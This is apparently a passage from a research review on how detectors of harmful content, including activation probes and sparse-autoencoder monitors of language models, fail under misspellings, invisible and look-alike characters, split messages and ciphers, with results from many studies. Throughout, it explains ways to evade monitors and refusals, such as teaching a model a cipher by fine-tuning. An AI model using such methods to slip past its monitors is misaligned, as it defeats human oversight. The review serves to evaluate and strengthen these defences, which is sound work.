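A classifier of toxic comments held up better than the systems Eger and colleagues tested on three other language tasks. Its AUROC fell by 30% only when the program replaced 90% of the characters. Since an AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, a 30% fall takes a good score more than halfway to useless. Replacing just one character in ten lowered the toxicity score of 24.1% of toxic comments, but raised the score of only 3.2% of harmless ones. The damage depended on which words changed. In 55% of the successful cases, the altered words included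 at least one from a list of just 20 offensive words, even though the program picked characters at random. Someone who targeted those words would presumably succeed more often.

In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) altered text in ways that readers can't see, including with invisible characters and exact look-alikes, and used a search program to choose where to put them. In one example, a toxicity classifier's score for an insult fell from 96.8% to 8.2%. Across several kinds of language system, including commercial products from Google and Microsoft, one such change could reduce performance significantly and three could make most systems useless. Spam-filter engineers had already discussed invisible characters in 2018, after finding them in extortion emails. Boucher and colleagues were surprised that developers of newer systems had not taken the same precautions,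 and they recommended cleaning text before tokenizing it.

Cleaning is easy for characters on a list of known look-alikes, but no list is complete. Deng, Linsky and Wright (2020), in *Weaponizing Unicodes with Deep Learning*, counted about 5,000 single-character look-alikes in the official Unicode database, out of 143,859 characters in the standard. Their image-comparison model proposed 8,452 more candidates, and a sample suggested that at least some were genuine. Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu, in *The Lies Characters Tell*, avoid needing a list by blanking out every non-Latin character and using a large language model to fill the gaps. Such a model is much better at reading damaged words than the classifiers of 2019 were.

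### What people write when a filter stops them

Most of these experiments used alterations invented by researchers. In *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022), Le, Lee and colleagues compared such alterations with what people write. They used the method of Eger and colleagues to generate about 19,000 look-alike respellings of offensive words, and found only 25 of them in 34 million comments on news sites. They then collected more than 600,000 human-written respellings from other online text, matching words by sound so that "republikan" counted as a version of "republican". People also repeat letters, insert hyphens and capitalise part of a word to change its emphasis.

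Le and colleagues attacked classifiers for toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying, and measured how often a program could respell a correctly flagged text so that the classifier missed it. After they added defences that stripped accents, replaced look-alike characters with plain letters and corrected spelling, look-alike respellings succeeded only about 11% of the time, but respellings collected from real people still succeeded 73.7% of the time. The spelling corrector had learned to undo slips such as swapped letters, but deliberate respellings follow no such fixed pattern.

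One example comes from live chat on Roblox, an online gaming platform popular with children, where the moderation system replaces blocked text with hash signs. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and Hasan (2026) recorded the screen in four popular games during 2024 and 2025 and extracted about two million messages from the video. The system had masked text in 4.3% of them. Kaushik and Hasan read 12,612 messages from 94 repeatedly masked users to see what people do after a message is blocked.

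Many of these users tried again. Some wrote a word as it sounds, added punctuation or replaced a letter with a symbol, as in "n@me". Others used abbreviations and code words. The most frequent pattern was to spread a word or sentence over several messages. Users could see from the hash signs which attempts had failed, and some tried one variant after another until something appeared on screen. Like Hosseini and colleagues, these users were adaptive attackers, but they had no technical knowledge.

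Kaushik and Hasan give no success rate for any technique, and they chose users who had already been blocked often, so their findings are weak evidence of how common evasion is on Roblox as a whole. Some of the odd spellings may also be accidental, because many players are young. A video recording can't reveal invisible characters or exact look-alikes, so the study would have missed them even if they were common. The study does show that respelling is one of several evasion techniques. A perfect spelling corrector wouldn't help with a code word, or with a sentence split over four messages that the system judges one at a time. Kaushik and Hasan suggest using fast pattern matching for spelling variants, which would free language models to judge whole conversations.

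### Detectors of harmful content today

Later classifiers still have this weakness. In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) call current detectors highly vulnerable to small changes in wording or spelling. They cite a 2024 experiment in which look-alike and invisible characters reduced a hate-speech classifier's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%. That classifier used ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, so the result doesn't show how a large current model would perform.

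Chai and colleagues' own defence uses a large language model to rewrite the message several times with the same meaning. A detector then scores the original and all the rewrites, and the basic version averages the scores. If a misspelled threat scores 0.1 and four rewrites score 0.9 each, the average is 0.74, which is above a threshold of 0.5. Chai and colleagues argue that this should work against new kinds of alteration, because an attacker has to preserve the meaning and the detector correctly classifies most ways of expressing it.

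The argument is incomplete for misspelled messages, because the rewrites preserve the meaning only if the language model can read the misspelled text. The defence also takes a lot of computation, since every message must be rewritten and scored several times.

### From old classifiers to probes

Probes differ from these classifiers in some ways, but they also learn from labelled examples, and nothing in their training stops them from relying on a few telling words. Chosen alterations probably also reduce a probe's accuracy more than random ones do. The typing errors that David and colleagues tried on a probe were closer to ordinary bad typing than to a search for the most damaging edit. Someone who could see the probe's decisions, as Roblox players can see the hash signs, might well do more damage.

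However, the old classifiers were much worse than large language models at recovering a damaged word. In tests by Jones and colleagues, BERT's average accuracy fell from 86.2% to 15.7% when a search program shuffled the inner letters of words to mislead it. DeepSeek-Reasoner lost only four points on maths problems when every word was shuffled. The comparison favours DeepSeek-Reasoner because nobody chose its shuffles to mislead it, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. A probe can benefit from the large model's ability to recover damaged words, while a small text classifier is still about as vulnerable as Perspective was in 2017.

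Some disguises that worked well against earlier classifiers may also make a request unreadable to the language model it is meant for. People can still read an insult on a website when it contains look-alike or invisible characters, but invisible characters were enough to make Llama-3.1-70B fail most maths problems.

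## Do internal monitors detect harm, or the wording that goes with it?

A probe might depend on a few telling words, as Perspective did, even though its input is the activations of a model that represents the meaning of the request. If most of the harmful examples in its training data contain similar words or are phrased similarly, the probe can separate them from the benign ones without detecting harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that existing probes mostly rely on such patterns.

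### Near-perfect scores on familiar data

Wang and colleagues trained probes on seven models with between 4 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each probe used the last layer's activations at the last token of the prompt. Its training data combined up to 500 harmful questions from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions with up to 500 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Every probe correctly classified more than 98% of further examples from the two datasets used to train it.

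They then tested the probes on prompts from other sources. Dolly is another set of ordinary instructions, while HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of prompts that four of the 14 probes classified correctly.

| Model and harmful training set | Familiar data | Dolly (benign) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
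| Llama-3.1-8B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The 14 probes caught between 0% and 43% of unfamiliar harmful requests and correctly passed 79% to 95% of the Dolly prompts. The probes therefore classified most unfamiliar prompts as benign, whether harmful or not.

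To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first compared them with naive Bayes classifiers, which only count how often each word or short sequence of words appears in the harmful and the benign training examples. On familiar data, these classifiers were right 84% to 100% of the time, and usually more than 95%. Probes on the first layer, where a model has done little to combine words into a meaning, were right 94% to 98% of the time. Familiar data is evidently so easy to classify that a high score on it is little evidence of understanding.

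Next, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each request with harmless ones while keeping the sentence's form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original requests still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o also changed the sentence's form, the probes flagged at most 17%. The team also tested the probes on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of these.

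Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn trigger words and typical forms of instruction rather than harmfulness. The rewording experiment is the weakest part of their case. Their probes had already labelled most unfamiliar prompts, including harmful ones, as benign, so they may have labelled the reworded requests benign only because the wording was unfamiliar. Rewording the harmful originals in the same way would help settle this.

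### Equal accuracy from different cues

A probe and a word counter can be equally accurate while relying on different cues. If a telltale word appears in all the harmful requests and no harmless ones, a classifier can get a perfect score by detecting either the word or the harm. Determining which one it detects requires examples that share the same topic and vocabulary but differ in harmfulness.

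In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) collected pairs of requests on the same topic and in similar wording, one harmful and one legitimate. For example, asking how to deploy a malicious program and asking how to analyse it after an attack can involve the same technical terms. Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed them by hand. The main set has 70 pairs.

Schwarz used AdvBench and Alpaca to train probes on five models and to train two text classifiers that count words or short character sequences. On a broad mix of harmful and harmless prompts, the text classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987, and the probes reached 0.996 to 0.999. On the pairs, the text classifiers fell to 0.535 and 0.567, barely better than guessing, but the probes reached 0.701 to 0.860. The probes must have used information that the text classifiers lacked, so their similar scores on the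 broad mix were misleading.

The probes were still far from usable. Schwarz set each threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests in the broad data. At those thresholds, the probes flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate requests in the pairs. Other types of probe, trained on the same data, flagged at most 21% of the legitimate requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

When Schwarz trained probes on the pairs, their AUROC on held-out pairs rose to between 0.980 and 0.995 across the three models tested. The activations therefore contain information that separates the two kinds of request, but training on broad data doesn't teach a probe to use it. Some of that information may be wording, because a classifier that used only word counts reached 0.955 when trained on the pairs.

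Schwarz's probes also flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with the 40% to 80% that Wang and colleagues reported. The two teams used different layers, readout positions and thresholds, any of which could explain the gap. Probes therefore do not always flag harmless prompts frequently because of alarming words. But a good result on XSTest is not very reassuring, since the same probes flagged most of the legitimate requests in the pairs.

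### From false alarms to misses

A false alarm on "How to kill a Python process" suggests that the word "kill" can push a harmless prompt over the threshold. For a misspelling to make the monitor miss a harmful request, it must also remove the word's effect on the activations, and the rest of the request must score below the threshold without it.

A probe can be sensitive to a keyword and still catch a harmful request in which that keyword is misspelled. Suppose an alarming word adds 2 to the probe's score, a typical form of instruction adds 1.5, and the threshold is 1. A harmless prompt that contains only the word scores 2 and triggers a false alarm. A harmful request with both cues scores 3.5. If a misspelling removes the word's contribution, the request still scores 1.5, which is above the threshold.

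The probes still flagged most of the requests after GPT-4o had made them harmless by removing the harmful words, which suggests that the probes often respond to something other than those words. Misspelling the words in the original requests would therefore probably not stop the probes from flagging most of them, unless the errors also disturbed the rest of the activation. This applies only to requests that resemble the training data, because Wang and colleagues' probes missed most other harmful requests even when every word was spelled correctly.

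GPT-4o was instructed to replace harmful words with words that sound or look similar, and one of the examples it was given was "lauder clothes" for "launder money". A model could easily take "lauder" for a misspelling of "launder". The probe may therefore have raised some of its alarms because the model read past the apparent spelling error and guessed the harmful word.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) describes a false alarm that may have been a response to wording rather than harm. A novelist asks for names of fictional diseases and suggests "brucillex syndrome", altered from the name of a real disease, brucellosis. An existing probe flagged the message, and He and colleagues attribute this to the invented name. However, the message also contains the correctly spelled "brucellosis", so the example doesn't show that the altered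 name alone was enough to trigger the probe.

### How much comes from narrow training?

Wang and colleagues trained each of their probes to detect harm using a single dataset. Training on one dataset cannot distinguish between features that come from the prompts' harmfulness and features that come from the habits of the people who wrote them.

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) trained probes on many more sources. They used 13 datasets, nine of which contain harmful prompts or attempts to hijack a model, and always tested on a dataset left out of training. Probes on three models reached AUROCs of about 0.98 to 0.99 on AdvBench and 0.81 to 0.89 on HarmBench, so they did learn something that carries over to new data.

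These AUROCs can't be compared directly with the percentages in the table above, which depend on a threshold. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) offers a closer comparison, with probes that also read the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. After training on the other datasets in a collection of 18, a probe caught 43% of HarmBench when it read the last token of the user's message and 65% when it read the last token before the model's reply. The probes of Wang and colleagues caught 7.5% and 29.0% with the same model. Broader training probably explains much of that difference, although the two teams also used different types of classifier.

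Broader training didn't make the probes reliable. In Fomin's experiment, leaving out whole datasets lowered the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.996 to 0.912. With a false positive rate of 1%, David and Fomin's probes caught 21% to 78% of AdvBench, depending on the model, and only 17% to 31% of HarmBench.

Some of the remaining weakness may come from how researchers build these datasets. Six of Fomin's datasets contain only harmful prompts and five contain only benign ones, so a probe that detects which dataset a prompt comes from can often label it correctly without detecting harm. A classifier trained to identify a prompt's dataset from the model's activations was right 89% of the time.

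The models themselves seem able to recognise harmful prompts. When Wang and colleagues asked three models directly whether a prompt was harmful, each recognised at least 96.5% of HarmBench and 99.2% of AdvBench. David and Fomin tried to help a probe use this ability by adding a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to begin its reply by classifying the message as malicious or benign. The probe read the activations at the instruction's last token. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average AUROC on unseen datasets rose from 0.898 to 0.936, and the share of HarmBench caught at a 1% false positive rate rose from 24% to 45%.

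David and Fomin also tried an instruction with the meaningless labels "A" and "B". The average AUROC was almost as high, at 0.934, so words such as "malicious" in the instruction can't explain the improvement in ranking. But with these labels the average catch rate at 1% false positives fell by 8 points, whereas naming the real classes raised it by 20. They don't take the improvement as proof that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

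### How a probe combines its scores

He and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, attribute part of the reliance on keywords to how probes combine token scores. Many probes that score every token of a conversation give most of the weight to the highest scores. This suits a conversation with one harmful passage, but the name of a virus in a crossword clue can then outweigh everything around it. Anthropic researchers had trained an earlier probe with plenty of benign text about biology, but the false alarms persisted.

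That earlier probe averages the scores over windows of 16 tokens and gives the highest windows most of the influence during training. He and colleagues changed the rule so that several windows have to agree:

score = (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*₈) / 8

where *m*₁ to *m*₈ are the eight highest window scores in the conversation. To get a high total, a harmful conversation needs about eight high windows. To get a low total, a benign conversation has to keep even its eight most suspicious windows low.

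They also added a penalty during training for window scores that vary a lot:

penalty = Σ *p*·(*m* − *μ*)² / Σ *p*

Here *m* is a window's score, *p* is a weight between 0 and 1 that is larger for higher-scoring windows, and *μ* is the weighted average of all the window scores. The penalty discourages isolated spikes. He and colleagues applied it only to benign conversations, because a harmful one may have harmful passages in separate places.

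Together, the two changes raised the true-positive rate at 1% false positives by a relative 35.55%. With that gain, a probe that had caught 60% of harmful conversations would catch about 81%. AUROC rose only from 0.974 to 0.982, because it was already close to its maximum. The table separates the effects of the two changes on conversations about biology. Its scores are a version of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale, with a maximum of 100.

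| Training method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest windows dominate | 65.35 | 60.87 | 70.53 |
| Highest windows dominate, with penalty | 68.99 | 63.20 | 72.81 |
| Average of the eight highest windows | 78.83 | 77.72 | 82.87 |
| Average of the eight highest, with penalty | 82.15 | 80.47 | 84.62 |

The new rule accounts for most of the improvement. This is good evidence that some errors come from how a probe combines its scores rather than from anything missing in the activations.

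The explanation He and colleagues give for why the rule works is less convincing. Each window starts one token after the previous one, so a token in the middle of a long conversation belongs to 16 overlapping windows. If that token scores 16 and all the others score 0, each of those 16 windows averages 1. The average of the eight highest windows is then also 1, the same as the single highest. The rule can't by itself screen out one extreme token, so its benefit must come at least partly from how it changes what the probe learns.

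Keywords also remained a problem. He and colleagues wrote 448 plainly harmless prompts around 64 terms associated with biological weapons, in settings such as crossword clues, translations and typo corrections. Every probe did worse on these than on the ordinary biology tests. The new probe beat the earlier one by only 1.5 points of AUROC with Llama-3.1-8B and 2.7 with Qwen3-8B. A language model they had retrained as a text classifier got worse by a similar amount, so reading the text instead of activations does not fix keyword dependence.

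Other evidence suggests that training data causes more of the problem. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studies probes that look for hostile instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads. A new type of classifier trained on the standard data still flagged most harmless look-alikes, and false alarms fell only with new training data. Schwarz's improvement from training on matched pairs also fits this explanation. The two explanations are compatible, since a rule that favours isolated high scores causes the most errors when the probe has learned from its training data to give certain words high scores.

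The new rule could make misspelled requests easier or harder to detect. A probe that needs high scores in several windows should depend less on one word, so misspelling that word should matter less. But if errors throughout a message lower all the scores a little, requiring eight high windows could make a miss more likely. He and colleagues didn't test typing errors, and their experiment with altered text used ciphers.

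### When one token changes the features

Monitors built on sparse-autoencoder features might make it easier to spot when a monitor relies on keywords, but only if the features stay stable when the wording changes slightly. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) tested that stability in two versions of Gemma 2 and in Llama 3 8B.

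They compared two texts by their most active features:

concept overlap = |*A* ∩ *B*| / *k*

where *A* and *B* are the sets of the *k* most active features for each text, and |*A* ∩ *B*| is the number of features in both sets. If two texts share 2 of their 5 most active features, the overlap is 40%. They read the features after adding "The previous sentence is about" to each text, so that the last activation would reflect its content.

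A search program then looked for the single token that would change the features most, at each position in turn. One replacement reduced the overlap with the original text to roughly 20% to 30%. Li and colleagues had picked pairs of unrelated texts whose overlap was mostly below 30%, so after one change a text could share about as few features with its original version as with an unrelated text. When used instead to increase the overlap with an unrelated text, the program nearly doubled it. It could also switch off about 90% of the individual features that the researchers selected.

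The model's activations seemed to change much less. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on them to recognise harmful requests and three other properties of a text. The altered texts raised the probes' miss rates by 0 to 4.5 percentage points, and by at most 2.3 points for harmful requests. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's own representation stayed largely the same.

The evidence for that is a little weaker than it sounds, because a probe's miss rate can stay steady even if the activations move a long way at right angles to its weights. The search program was also trying to change the features, not to fool the probes, and a program that targeted a probe might well do more damage. The experiment still shows that a probe on raw activations can keep working when the list of active features has changed almost completely.

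Ordinary edits changed the active features less. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. These versions kept 66% to 73% of the most active features on average, and none switched any of the selected features on or off. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, small changes to punctuation or single words also altered the set of active features less than adding irrelevant context or wrapping the prompt in other text did.

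Part of the loss of overlap may also be harmless. Some autoencoders keep only a fixed number of features and set the rest to zero, so a tiny change can zero out a feature near the cutoff. In one example from *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), which used an autoencoder with a limit of 128, paraphrasing a passage about ad blockers moved a feature from 128th place to 134th, and it missed the cutoff by just 0.018. Such losses would barely affect a monitor that relies on strongly active features, but they count fully against the overlap.

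These results are also hard to apply to misspellings. Most of the texts had between 5 and 30 tokens, and replacing one token in a text that short can change its meaning. Li and colleagues assume that a small edit changes the meaning only slightly, which holds for most words but fails for a word like "not" or for the name of the thing requested. If the meaning did change, the features should change too. A misspelling normally preserves the intended meaning, so the experiment is only indirect evidence that misspelling could disturb a monitor based on features, and it doesn't estimate how often this would happen.

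Even without altered spelling, features have done worse than raw activations on unfamiliar data. In Fomin's tests with Llama-3.1-8B on held-out datasets, a classifier using features reached an AUROC of 0.838, compared with 0.912 for the probe on raw activations. Across the models Fomin checked, 28% to 44% of the most influential features depended on particular datasets, meaning that their weights shrank sharply or changed sign when one dataset was missing from the training data. A feature's readable label therefore does not guarantee that the classifier uses it to detect harm.

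## Can a cipher hide a harmful request from a monitor?

Misspelling a word removes at most a few of the cues that a monitor may rely on, but a cipher replaces every familiar word, so a monitor that depends on wording can't recognise the request. The model also has to decode the cipher before it can do anything harmful with the request. The danger therefore depends on how well the model can decode it, and on whether the decoded meaning is detectable in the text or activations that the monitor checks.

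### Models read more than their safety training covers

Researchers first studied ciphers as a way to get past a model's own refusals. In 2023, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt attributed this weakness to what they called mismatched generalization. A model learns to read from vast and varied text but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples, so it can understand some requests in a form that its safety training never covered. Early tests supported this explanation. Yuan and colleagues found in 2024 that some ciphers got past the safety training of leading models almost every time in several areas of harm. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) applies the same explanation to harmful requests in less common languages.

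Newer evaluations of open models show a smaller effect, partly because the models often can't decode the request. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that none of the models it tested could read a simple letter-shift cipher, and that Llama-3.1-8B couldn't read Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Two Qwen2.5 models could read Base64, but only about a fifth of their replies to 150 harmful prompts scored above 0.3 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The models date from 2024 and have at most 32 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

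A model that has learned a cipher still reasons less well in it than in plain text. Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, taught several models a letter-substitution cipher and gave them multiple-choice science questions. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 83.4% correct in plain text to 24% in cipher, about what guessing would give. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 94.8% to 61%, and GPT-4 from 96.3% to 70%. An encoded request that gets past a monitor may therefore still produce a poor answer, but this is less of a safeguard with larger models.

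Unusual tokenization leaves the text unchanged and usually lowers a model's accuracy less than a cipher does. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that splitting text into tokens at random lowered a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy by 29.8% on a task about the letters inside words. However, an 8-billion-parameter version lost only about 1 to 5 points on six general multiple-choice tests, even when the questions were heavily split.

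Safety training normally uses only the default split of text into tokens. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) reports that splitting the same request differently can weaken this training's effect, and its tests include dedicated safety classifiers. A text classifier usually receives characters and splits them itself, so it sees an odd split only if the system passes on the user's token IDs. A probe lacks this protection because it reads the activations that the odd split produced.

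### Why understanding should leave a trace

A text classifier has to decode a cipher by itself, while a probe can use the model's own decoding. The main argument for probes is that a model can't act on a request without representing what the request means.

Apart from random choices between likely words, a model's reply depends only on its activations. If two requests in the same cipher lead to systematically different replies, their activations must therefore differ at some layer and position. In the best case, a probe misses only requests that the model can't decode and so can't usefully answer.

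This doesn't guarantee that a particular probe will detect the difference, because the meaning may be at a position the probe doesn't read. A model might decode each word at that word's last token and never combine the results at the end of the message, where many probes read activations.

A probe on the request may also miss its meaning if the model decodes the request only while writing its reply, as Zhuo and colleagues saw with some damaged maths problems. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) describes a probe that reads the first few tokens of the reply instead. It reached AUROCs of 0.968 to 1.000 on seven models. In that test, users wrote the beginning of the model's reply themselves, so the result shows that reading later can work, but not that it works for ciphers.

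Even if a probe reads the activation at the right position and time, the meaning may lie in a direction that the probe doesn't measure. The earlier probe has weights *w* = (2, 1, −1). If a harmful request in plain text shifts the activation by (1, 0, 0), the score rises by 2. If the same request in cipher shifts it by (0, 1, 1), the score changes by 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. The model's later layers can still use that shift to write a harmful reply.

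Verma and colleagues provide some evidence that models represent ciphers differently. They compared the activations of Llama 3.3 70B for English sentences with those for translations into 53 natural languages and 20 ciphers. Their score is

U = (average similarity of true pairs) − (average similarity of mismatched pairs)

where similarity is the cosine between two activations, each averaged over all the tokens of a sentence. A high U means that a sentence and its translation have more similar activations than two unrelated sentences do. The score was much lower for ciphers than for natural languages. Verma and colleagues take this as a sign that the model fails to represent the meaning of ciphered text. It could also mean that the model represents the meaning in other directions, which the score can't detect.

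### When a model learns a cipher

He and colleagues tested the argument by changing which ciphers the model could read without changing the probe. They had trained the probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations from plain conversations. They then encoded conversations with five ciphers and measured the probe's AUROC, first on the original model and then on versions that had each learned one cipher. They taught each cipher by fine-tuning the model (continuing its training) on encoded chat logs and lessons explaining the cipher. The table gives the results for their new probe.

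| Kind of cipher | Before the model learned it | After the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Letters become character codes | 0.613 | 0.980 |
| Letters change places by a numerical rule | 0.620 | 0.988 |
| Letters become grid coordinates | 0.615 | 0.971 |
| Neighbouring letters swap places | 0.642 | 0.989 |
| Letters become other letters | 0.615 | 0.987 |

Three other kinds of probe gave similar results, with AUROCs that rose from about 0.60 to between 0.96 and 0.99. He and colleagues give the best result as 0.9885, but their detailed results include a 0.9894. On plain text the AUROC was 0.999.

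This is good evidence that decoding a harmful request affects the model's activations in a way a probe can detect. The probe wasn't trained on ciphers and didn't change, so the improvement in detection must come from what the model had learned.

Prompt length could explain why the scores before learning are a little above the 0.5 expected from guessing, even if the model understood nothing. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* that length alone separated the harmful and benign prompts of a widely used test set with an AUROC of 0.654. Most ciphers preserve differences in length. Some also preserve spaces and punctuation, which could give a probe further clues.

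The scores after learning may make the probe look better than it is, because He and colleagues report only AUROC for the ciphers. A fall from 0.999 to between 0.971 and 0.989 means the probe wrongly ranks 11 to 29 of every 1,000 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, up from one. In the typing-error test by David and colleagues, a smaller fall in AUROC went with more than five times as many misses at a strict threshold. The ciphers could easily have increased misses by more than that at a 1% false-positive rate.

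The harmful and harmless conversations were probably also easy to tell apart. The same probe averaged only 0.982 on plain text in the main biology tests, so a score of 0.999 suggests that the cipher experiment used the easier of the two test sets, which combines harmful conversations about biological weapons with harmless chats on random subjects. A probe could separate these by topic, in which case the experiment would show only that the topic of an encoded conversation reaches the activations, not that its harmfulness does. *Trojan-Speak* (2026), which is mainly about bypassing a safeguard, reports a similar jump after a model learned to decode, including when both the harmful and benign material concerned biology.

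A probe can still work after further training has changed the model underneath it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested harm probes trained on base models in four families. The probes ranked plain requests about equally well on two later versions of each model, although the direction that best detected harm had rotated by up to 35 degrees. This may be because, even at 35 degrees, the old direction picks up about 82% of any movement along the new one (the cosine of 35 degrees is about 0.82). But a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, which matters for any developer who wants to leave a probe unchanged.

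### Testing ciphers the probe has never seen

A customer who can fine-tune a company's model could teach it a cipher that the company's monitors can't read. Youstra and colleagues built the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark, or CIFR, to test monitors in this situation. They used Llama 3.1 70B because smaller models handled ciphers poorly. Some of the fine-tuned versions had learned ordinary skills, such as answering questions about proteins, and others had learned to answer harmful requests in cipher.

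Their probe was linear and read the last token at layer 32. Its training data came from several fine-tuned versions, four of which used ciphers. They kept three other ciphers for testing. Two of these, a letter substitution and a method that hides the message in ordinary-looking verse, resembled ciphers in the training data. The third, which turned letters into grid coordinates, counted as a new cipher family.

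The table shows the percentage of harmful encoded requests caught by the probe, OpenAI's moderation tool (a text classifier), and two prompted monitors. One prompted monitor was a frontier model that the customer had not fine-tuned, which judged the conversation. The other was the fine-tuned model, which judged the request itself.

| Monitor | Four ciphers from the probe's training data | New substitution cipher | New verse cipher | New cipher family |
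|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation tool | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Frontier model | 45.8 to 100 | 100 | 80.7 | 100 |
| Fine-tuned model itself | 87.4 to 99.9 | 99.7 | 88.5 | 99.7 |
| Linear probe | 100 | 96.8 | 99.3 | 99.5 |

The moderation tool failed almost completely, as expected of a classifier that can't decode the ciphers. The prompted monitors did well on ciphers that look like gibberish and worse on verse. Their prompts included explicit instructions to look for encoded messages, with examples, so they may have flagged anything that looked strange without decoding it, and a poem doesn't look strange. The fine-tuned model could in principle decode the verse, but a customer who controls its training could also teach it to give false verdicts.

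At the middle of three thresholds, the probe caught 99.6% of harmful requests on average and wrongly flagged 0.5% of benign ones. At the strictest threshold, it raised almost no false alarms but caught fewer harmful requests, 96.8% on average and 91.3% for the hardest cipher. Youstra and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker, who might choose a cipher because the probe misses it.

The unseen ciphers may have been more like the training ciphers than they sound. Both verse ciphers produce text that looks like poetry, and grid coordinates are strings of digits, like the character codes in the training data. If the probe learned to recognise how the model represents encoded text, these similarities would help it as much as a general ability to detect harm would.

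### A hundred directions

Youstra and colleagues also asked how many different directions in the activations could identify harmful requests. They trained a probe, removed from every activation the part that lay along the probe's direction, and trained a new probe on what was left. If *ŵ* is the direction scaled to length 1, the removal step is in effect

*x*′ = *x* − (*ŵ*·*x*) *ŵ*

In two dimensions, if *x* = (3, 4) and *ŵ* = (1, 0), removing the part of *x* along *ŵ* leaves (0, 4). The old probe now gives every request the same score, so a new probe can succeed only by finding a direction at right angles to the first. Over 500 repetitions of this process, the AUROC on test data stayed almost perfect for about 100 directions and above chance for about 300.

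They conclude that harm occupies a many-dimensional part of the activation space, and that any single probe might miss harmful content expressed in another direction. This would make the third gap in the argument for probes a practical problem. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* also supports this conclusion, because in most of its models the direction it used to detect harm at the start of a reply was almost at right angles to the direction that controls refusal.

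However, the hundred directions that separate the examples in CIFR may not all represent harm. The encoded requests differ from the benign prompts in appearance as well as harmfulness, and they come from differently trained versions of the model. A probe could use directions that reflect any of these differences.

To check that the directions influence the model's behaviour, Youstra and colleagues added some of them to the activations while the model wrote a reply. Answers to a benign question hardly changed, but a strong enough push made the model answer a harmful request that it normally refuses. In their examples for the first direction, a strong push either way had this effect. If the direction represented harm, opposite pushes should have opposite effects. A large disturbance to the activations may be enough to disrupt refusal.

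### Does the probe need to see ciphers in training?

Youstra and colleagues found that a probe trained only on plain text did not perform well enough on unseen ciphers, and that adding one cipher family to its training data improved it greatly. The probe in He and colleagues' experiment needed no ciphers in its training data. Several differences between the experiments could explain this apparent conflict.

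One difference is that Youstra and colleagues report accuracy at a threshold, while He and colleagues report AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Suppose plain harmful requests score about 3, plain benign ones about −3, and the threshold is 0. If encoding lowers every score by 4, harmful requests score about −1 and benign ones about −7. The probe still ranks every harmful request above every benign one, so its AUROC is 1, but it flags none of the harmful requests. This difference alone could let a probe do very well in He and colleagues' experiment and fail in CIFR.

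The disagreement may also be smaller than the wording suggests. Youstra and colleagues' chart comparing training sets has a scale that starts at 93%, so the plain-text probe's accuracy was probably above that. If the test set also contained many prompts that were easy to classify, the probe could have scored that high while missing many harmful requests in cipher.

The probes also used different activations. He and colleagues combined activations from all layers and took scores from many positions in each conversation. Conversations in their biology and chemistry data average about 3,000 tokens. The CIFR probe used one layer at the last token of a short request, so it was far less likely to include the position where the meaning appears.

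The kind of cipher could also matter. All five ciphers that He and colleagues used change individual characters and produce text with no obvious meaning of its own. If a harmful message is instead hidden in a poem, a model that reads the message also represents the poem's own meaning, which could pull a probe's score towards benign.

Finally, He and colleagues used encoded chat logs to teach their model to decode, whereas the CIFR models also learned to give harmful answers in cipher. That extra training may have made their activations less like those a plain-text probe was trained on. Neither paper distinguishes between these explanations. A developer who can't rule them out has a reason to include ciphers in the training data, though doing so creates another problem.

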